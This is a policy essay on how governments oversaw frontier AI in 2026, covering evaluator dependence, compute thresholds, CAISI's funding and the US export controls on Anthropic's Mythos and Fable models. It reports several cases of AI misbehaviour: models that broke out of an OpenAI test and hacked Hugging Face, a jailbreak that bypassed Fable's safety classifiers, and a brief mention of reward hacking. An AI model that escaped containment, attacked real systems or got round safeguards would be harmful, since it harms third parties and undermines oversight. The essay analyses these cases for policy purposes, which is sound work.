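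Outside evaluators who are given access still depend on the company. In 2026 METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. It received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research is speeding up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of it. The Associated Press pointed out that companies can also limit evaluators' access or stop working with them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

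Regulators depended on disclosure in the Hugging Face case. One of the models involved was unreleased, so no outside customer could have noticed a problem with it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

But OpenAI was slow to connect the attack with its own test, and a legal duty to disclose everything it knew would not have alerted anyone to something it had not noticed. Regulators knowing less than developers is only part of the difficulty, because sometimes the developer does not know either.

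### How poor evidence leads to inaction

A simple calculation shows why an honest regulator may do nothing. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is standard decision theory.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm. The regulator can instead order a delay, which gives the company time to remove the danger but loses 15 units of benefits. With no further information, releasing the model has an expected harm of 10 units (10% of 100), which is less than the 15 lost by delaying it. A regulator who cares only about the public should therefore allow the release, knowing that one such model in ten will be dangerous.

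Now suppose the regulator has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the safe ones, 170 in all. About 47% of the flagged models are dangerous, so releasing one would cause an average loss of 47, far more than the loss of 15 from a delay. The regulator therefore delays those 170 and releases the rest, including the 20 dangerous models the test missed. The delays cause a loss of 170 × 15 = 2,550, and the missed models cause a loss of 20 × 100 = 2,000. The total is 4,550, or 4.55 per model, less than half the loss from doing nothing.

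The benefit shrinks quickly as the test gets worse. In the table below, the test always flags 10% of safe models, and only the share of dangerous models it catches changes.

| Dangerous models caught | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Cost per model if the regulator delays flagged models | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 4.55 | Delay flagged models |
| 30% | 25% | 8.80 | Delay flagged models |
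| 16% | 15% | About 10 | Makes no difference |
| 10% | 10% | 10.50 | Ignore the test |

A test that flags 10% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones provides no information about which models are dangerous. If it catches between 10% and about 16% of dangerous models while still flagging 10% of safe ones, a flagged model is more likely than average to be dangerous. But the probability never rises above 15%, the point at which a delay becomes worthwhile, so a sensible regulator would still ignore the flag. An outside observer would see an agency that receives safety data, finds occasional warning signs and never acts on them.

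A good test can fall to this level when the regulator relies on the developer's evidence. Suppose independent testers with full access would catch 80% of dangerous models, but the regulator sees only what the developer chooses to test and submit. If the revealing result reaches the regulator in three of every eight cases that the testers would have caught, the catch rate falls to 30%. If it reaches the regulator in one of eight, the rate is 10% and the test is useless. This can happen without lies or bribes. The company might have tested for hacking but not deception, run the test in a setting that the model recognised as a test, or left out an odd result that its staff honestly blamed on a software fault.

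Political bias can produce the same inaction. A regulator might share the industry's dislike of delay so strongly that it counts a delay as a loss of 50 instead of 15. Even with the good test, it would allow the release of a flagged model, because the average loss from releasing one is 47. An ignorant regulator and a biased one may therefore have identical records, but a good test would change only the ignorant one's behaviour.

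The events of 2026 offer a rough trial of this. Without any test, the regulator in the example acts once its own estimate of the danger passes 15%, and a public hack can raise that estimate. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, several states opened inquiries, California sued and the AI Office sent formal questions. Regulators who had lacked information would behave this way. But the trial is not clean, because the same news also made voters angrier, which made it politically easier to act, and the AI Office's powers happened to begin in August.

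Legal standards of proof can hold regulators back further. In an ordinary American civil case, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. A model flagged by the good test has a 47% chance of being dangerous, so an agency that had to prove danger in court would lose on that evidence, even though delaying the model is clearly the better policy. Laws can avoid this problem by requiring something easier to prove. Under the AI Act, the Commission only has to show that a provider failed to evaluate its model properly or to answer a question. California's lawsuit depends partly on whether OpenAI described its testing truthfully. Proving these things takes less technical judgement than proving that a model is unsafe, which may be one reason so many interventions so far have been about privacy, honesty and paperwork.

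The example also suggests what expertise is worth. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage. If the harm of 100 stands for that sum, each unit is worth $10 million. Raising the catch rate from 30% to 80% then saves 4.25 units, or $42.5 million, per model tested, which is almost three times the money CAISI has for 2026. This estimate assumes a 10% risk, and at 0.1% the same test would be worthless. Regulators do not know the true risk, and estimating it takes much of the same expertise.

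### When the compute threshold misses the model

Lawmakers avoided some of these difficulties by using a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a law treats a model as frontier or high-risk. An official can apply the threshold without understanding the model. The count is a single number, and a company knows roughly what it will be before training begins.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explained that regulators could use compute to track new models and roughly predict their abilities while developers improved them mainly through pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and more computing at this stage gave a more capable model. Caputo warned that this link was weakening because companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model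 reason for longer before it answers.

Efficiency gains weaken it too, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency rises about sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold. The table shows how much computing each rate implies for a model that would take 10^26 operations today, the threshold in SB 53.

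| | Efficiency rises sixfold a year | Efficiency rises threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

At the faster rate, a developer could match a model that just qualifies under SB 53 using a sixth of the computing after one year and a thirty-sixth after two, which would put the new model far below the law's threshold. The EU presumes systemic risk above a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A model of the same ability would need less computing than that after about 15 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but to do so it has to judge the model's abilities, which the threshold was meant to spare it from doing.

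Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability almost eightfold each year. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Matching a $100 million model would cost about $13 million a year later and less than $2 million after two years. Many more companies could afford that, including ones far below SB 53's revenue threshold.

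These projections matter more because the leading developers don't always use much more computing than the law's threshold. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier, and many used far less computing than the threshold, as IT之家 also reported. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high, so a regulator who relied on public estimates would have placed some models on the wrong side of the threshold.

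If Anthropic's figures follow SB 53's way of counting, most of its 2026 models fell below the act's threshold of 10^26 operations and needed no transparency report. Anthropic would still have to keep a safety framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold, as "most" implies. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have no obligations under the act, however capable its models were.

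Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which computing counts towards it. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, but developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the law probably doesn't count the large model's training towards the small model's total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computing a developer uses to produce the final model, partly to close this loophole. An official would then need the company's internal records to check the total, which would make the threshold less simple to apply.

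Regulators could measure something closer to ability, but the obvious substitutes have faults of their own. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan replied with data showing how much this leaves out. IT之家 gives the figures, which set each model's loss beside its score on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

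| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but very different abilities. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later training stage where the developer rewards a model for good answers. A limit based on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies can game a measure once it becomes a limit, and that capping pretraining might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the task as intended.

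Cravath (2026), a New York law firm, lists other ways to decide which models to regulate, including benchmark scores, revenue, number of users and how customers use the model. Revenue is easy to check but doesn't measure a model's abilities. Benchmarks measure them more directly, but they saturate, and someone has to run them. Kaplan favoured using several measures together. He suggested testing models after all training is complete, checking directly whether they can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, and placing outside auditors inside the companies. Apart from the revenue test, every option requires more skill and access than counting the operations used in training.

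Lowering the threshold raises a different objection. In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar, criticised a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that set the threshold at 10^25. He argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has an obvious interest in light regulation, but his point is fair. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover startups' ordinary models but miss efficient frontier models.

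Lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it listed the compute threshold first among the things lawmakers should build on. The legislature would still have to pass any change, and with a sixfold gain each year, missing one session would leave the threshold six times too high.

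### Money and staff

If thresholds cannot do the sorting, people have to. The two main government testers differ greatly in what they can afford.

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Transformer therefore puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together reported almost $5.8 million of federal lobbying, while CAISI had less than $4 million for all its work.

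Mint's *AI oversight* puts UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. Published comparisons with CAISI, its US counterpart, disagree. Transformer puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The difference comes mostly from the figures for CAISI's funding.

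| American figure | CAISI | UK AISI | UK AISI's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation plus this year's half of the loan | $15 million | $89 million | 5.9 |
| Appropriation alone | $10 million | $89 million | 8.9 |

Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press left it out. Even without the loan, the Associated Press's figure of one-eighth implies a British budget of about $80 million, so it probably used a slightly lower budget or an older exchange rate. The British body can spend about six times as much as CAISI this year, but its budget is closer to nine times the money that CAISI can expect every year. Both governments plan to increase these budgets.

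Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. With six times the money, it has up to twice as much per employee, which it can spend on computing, outside research or better pay. Its work is also more visible, since the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI include none from CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI is less skilled, because its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research at OpenAI, and it may have given the companies findings that they did not publish.

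The European Commission announced on 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, that 38 more people would join the AI Office to monitor AI companies, according to an Associated Press story on KIRO 7. That is about one new post for each company that received the Office's formal questions in August, and some of those companies employ thousands of people. The AI Office's total headcount overstates its enforcement strength, because other staff promote the use of AI in Europe.

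The Office can make up for some of this by getting better evidence. It may interview company employees during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer could report a test result that the company left out, which would raise the catch rate in the worked example without any testing. SB 53 protects whistleblowers in California too.

California's enforcers started with very little expertise. By mid-November 2025, seven weeks before SB 53 took effect, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). His office nonetheless brought the most ambitious case of 2026, basing its complaint largely on what OpenAI had published and told the state.

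Low government pay makes hiring harder. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a House hearing in July that people able to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to offer them "tours of duty", short spells in government. The main federal pay scale stops a little under $200,000 a year. Frontier developers advertise research jobs at well above that and usually add shares in the company. Even if each employee cost only $250,000 with overheads, CAISI's whole appropriation would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

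Governments and companies compete for the same small group of specialists. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53, lists 13 writers and five advisers. By the time it came out in November 2026, one writer had moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports under the law. Another writer had joined Anthropic, and one adviser had joined OpenAI. Such moves can spread knowledge between government and companies, and former officials may make companies more careful. But they also leave officials negotiating with recent colleagues, where Kwak expected cultural capture to grow.

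More expertise would not be enough where officials cannot use it, and CAISI is the clearest case. Its leadership has changed several times in 2026, and Reuters reported that in October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into White House offices. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked the model in June, and that the test results had little influence on the decision.

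## Who decided when the US government blocked two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, three days after the company released them. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. President Trump and a few senior officials appear to have made the decision, and CAISI, the government's testing centre, had little say in it. Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from anonymous sources.

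### Executive order 14409

Ten days before the block, Trump had signed executive order 14409, which sets up a voluntary procedure for checking powerful models before release. The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The procedure has three steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the US signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities.
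2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers that choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They also help the government choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of the institute that houses CAISI.

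Trump had rejected a draft in May that gave the government up to 90 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, the former AI czar, helped persuade Trump to hold the order back and dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days. If those reports are right, an outside adviser sympathetic to the industry helped weaken the procedure before it was adopted.

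The NSA both helps write the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that the government has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. CISA, another lead agency, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

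The order also leaves open what happens if the NSA objects to a model and the developer disagrees. Taking part is voluntary and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing, so under the order the developer could release the model anyway. Officials had 60 days to build the procedure, but on the tenth day the Commerce Department used a different law.

### The warning from Amazon

Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so in April Anthropic gave the first version only to selected organisations, to use in repairing their own systems. The company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor requests and block those that look like hacking.

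Some officials wanted export controls before Fable came out, according to two anonymous White House officials cited in *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story carried by the Spokesman-Review. The two said the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later disclosed it had given access to about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA then pushed for export controls, while others in the administration advised against such a drastic step. A person close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off the Korean firm and had not withheld its name.

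The immediate trigger was a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day. Jassy also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. No other company is publicly known to have warned the government about Fable.

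Accounts of the following day conflict. Politico reported that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's summary, *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Sacks said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign of treating Fable as a national security threat before it set a 90-minute deadline.

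Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the formal letter just after 5 pm, and Anthropic had taken both models offline by 10 pm. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, according to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official also said that when Amodei realised the letter would force him to take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the government used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the models from Americans as well.

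### A private letter and its legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to a single company to tell it that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about customers in China. This one required a licence before any foreign person could use the two models. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

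Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers doubted that either ground could support so broad an order. The military intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the rule that way.

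It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model over the internet. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control such use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights or code, only its answers. The department would probably reply that a rival could use those answers to train a copy, a risk Anthropic has often warned about. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground".

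The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, and the letter became public only after Bloomberg obtained it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics about the danger and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of the bypass. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

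Anthropic later tried Amazon's technique on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one working attack. This comparison is the right one because a bypass matters mainly if it gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Anthropic had a large financial stake, but cybersecurity experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem. The letter's first signatory, Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, likened the block to "the death penalty" for a speeding offence.

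The government had reasons for caution. One successful bypass might lead to others that exposed all of Mythos's hacking abilities, and the developer's assurance that this won't happen is weak evidence. A model can come back after a few weeks offline, while an attack on a bank may do permanent damage. But these arguments support a short pause while government experts check Amazon's report, and they do not explain why only Anthropic received a letter when Jassy had warned about every company's models.

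Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with similar questions on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked which bodies had tested the models, whether the department had applied the same standard to other developers, and who would decide when to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency process that the 2018 law requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

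At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter did not require one (S&P Global (2026)). He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision, saying it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's function.

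### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem. The NSA and CAISI judged the first changes inadequate, according to the US official quoted by Axios, and the company had to make more. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on standards and releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. He publicly explained that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). This explanation gives other developers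 little idea of what they would have to do.

Anthropic listed four commitments when it announced the return of its models:

- to give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research;
- to help develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

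Some of the commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing, and no public document makes them a condition of lifting the controls. But Anthropic made them after losing its two best models for more than two weeks, so calling them "voluntary" is generous. The company also called for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites an anonymous source who gave the model's "Mythos-like" capability as the reason. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's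 request and had shared the participants' names with officials. According to DW, OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July an anonymous source said the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that no such permission was "required or granted" and that Trump's June order barred compulsory licensing. The order is narrower than the official claimed, because it only declines to authorise licensing and leaves the government's other legal powers intact, including the export controls that Lutnick had just used.

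OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Altman had reason to flatter officials, but the changes suggest the testing had some effect.

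OpenAI was formally free to refuse. But at the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the route in the June order. After what happened to Anthropic, few developers would ignore that.

The review did not prevent the next incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and other models broke into Hugging Face in July during a test that OpenAI ran with the safety filters off. Testing how well a model's public safeguards resist misuse cannot show what the model will do when its developer runs it internally without those safeguards.

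### Who shaped the decisions

The table separates what officials did on the record from what anonymous sources or journalists reported.

| Person or body | Role in the Anthropic case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Directed Lutnick to act | An unnamed US official, in Axios |
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Signed the letters that imposed and eased the controls | The letters, described by Mayer Brown |
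| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Received Amazon's warning | Unnamed sources, in Herrera and Nolan |
| Defense Department, CIA and NSA | Pushed for export controls | One unnamed official, in The Spokesman-Review |
| Bessent and Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access | Transformer, which names no source for this |
| CAISI | Assessed the risks | Kessler's testimony, in S&P Global |
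| CAISI and the NSA | Rejected Anthropic's first fixes | An unnamed US official, in Axios |

Accounts differ most on CAISI's role. Kessler implied that its assessment was the basis of the block. Transformer concluded that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both cases. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

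If CAISI's researchers already thought so on 12 June, senior officials overrode their own experts, which would be political interference. But Anthropic reported the researchers' opinion on 30 June, and they may have formed it during the talks. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing its assessment, but by 30 June the White House had told it to stop publishing.

Politics may also have affected the choice of target. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that this led some people to suspect the government of singling Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection, and an anonymous senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning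 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The government also restricted OpenAI's model, which suggests that concern about hacking was real. But it made a request of OpenAI and gave Anthropic an order. Hostility towards Anthropic could explain the difference, and so could timing, because OpenAI had not yet released its model and could agree to a delay with much less disruption.

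The government may have had a further reason that it did not state. Semafor's single anonymous source linked the controls to fears that a group connected to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Hoefer also warned that such one-off decisions can accumulate into a policy that nobody has openly debated.

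The case weakens the claim that technical complexity stops governments from acting. Lutnick imposed the strongest restriction yet on an American frontier model about a day after Jassy's warning, and his department published no technical finding to support it. Officials can intervene without understanding a model well, but they are then more likely to block the wrong one.

Political pressure can also favour intervention, and the Trump administration faced pressure in both directions within a few weeks. Sacks had reportedly helped to shorten the review period in the June order, while the intelligence agencies pushed for controls on Anthropic.

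### CAISI's year

CAISI had difficulties both before and after the block. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns as its director after four days. The Commerce Department said only that, while Burns was still being brought on board, it had "decided to move in a different direction", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, replaced him.

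In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. The sources named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

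Politicians from both parties criticized the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because its findings help other researchers and have exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited that assessment in an August letter but complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)).

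Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months, and the director of CAISI's parent institute became acting head (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). Khanna's letter cited public reporting that Fall was ousted, but the first news reports called the departure a resignation and gave no reason. By early November CAISI still had no permanent leader. The account that CAISI reported informally to a White House office comes from two anonymous former officials.

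White House control over the centre is therefore better documented than any influence by AI companies. OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger CAISI, and Anthropic cited the centre's opinion in its defence. Companies trying to capture the regulator would have little reason to silence a testing body whose approval they found useful.

### Should the testers work closer to the President?

Closer links to the White House could give CAISI more influence. Some supporters of the change expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The June decisions partly support this view, since Cabinet members and White House staff made the important choices. Fall held technical meetings, while other officials had influence with the President. In Britain, UK AISI has a direct link to the head of government because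 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

Critics fear that political staff would alter or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to do this work. CAISI has had little protection in the Commerce Department, however. The White House removed its director and administration officials stopped its reports while it was there. Bills in Congress would establish the centre in law, making it harder to abolish.

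If CAISI advises a White House office informally and nobody outside sees the advice, the President's staff can ignore it, however good it is, without political consequences. Regular publication would make that harder, even if CAISI withheld the details of a jailbreak so that attackers could not copy it.

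## What else explains the low use, and is restraint sometimes right?

Even officials who were independent of industry and understood the technology might have left frontier developers alone before mid-2026. Most laws written for AI had not taken effect, and their scope was unclear. Governments also worried about trade and competition, and some believed that companies should regulate themselves.

### Powers that had not started

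Europe is the clearest example of how much it matters when a regulator lacks a legal power. In May 2026 the European Commission wanted to examine new models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but did not get access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Until August 2026, a company could refuse without risking a fine.

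But lawmakers chose those dates. EU negotiators agreed on duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, and the power to enforce them began almost 32 months later. Officials needed some of that time to hire staff and prepare the code of practice, though lawmakers could have allowed less.

Newness also cannot explain why regulators rarely used older laws. The GDPR applied in every EU country in 2023, but only Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing people's data.

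### Does the AI Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

No court has yet interpreted the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Hugging Face hack was not a planned real-world test, and MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the Act treats a model that breaks out of a contained test and affects real systems.

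Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He doubted that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. If he is right, only lawmakers can close the gap.

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

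The comparison makes sense as policy, because an exemption for research is easier to justify when the research stays contained. It is weaker as a reading of the text. The exemption ends when a provider markets a model or puts it into service, and an accident is neither. The Commission has a better argument for one of the two models than for the other:

- **GPT-5.6 Sol.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the same day that the attack began, by the account in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from development too, as KultureGeek notes. A company with such a model on the market may therefore have to control what the model does in its own laboratory.
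- **The unreleased model.** It did most of the work during the breach, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. But Article 55's duties begin once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. The exemption therefore gives OpenAI its best defence for the model that did the most damage.

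Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that a company can put an AI system into service by using it internally, without releasing it. The Act's exemption for earlier testing would then end when internal use began.

A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, research counts as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while work on new products falls into a different category. By the same logic, a model that helps build a company's next product would not qualify.

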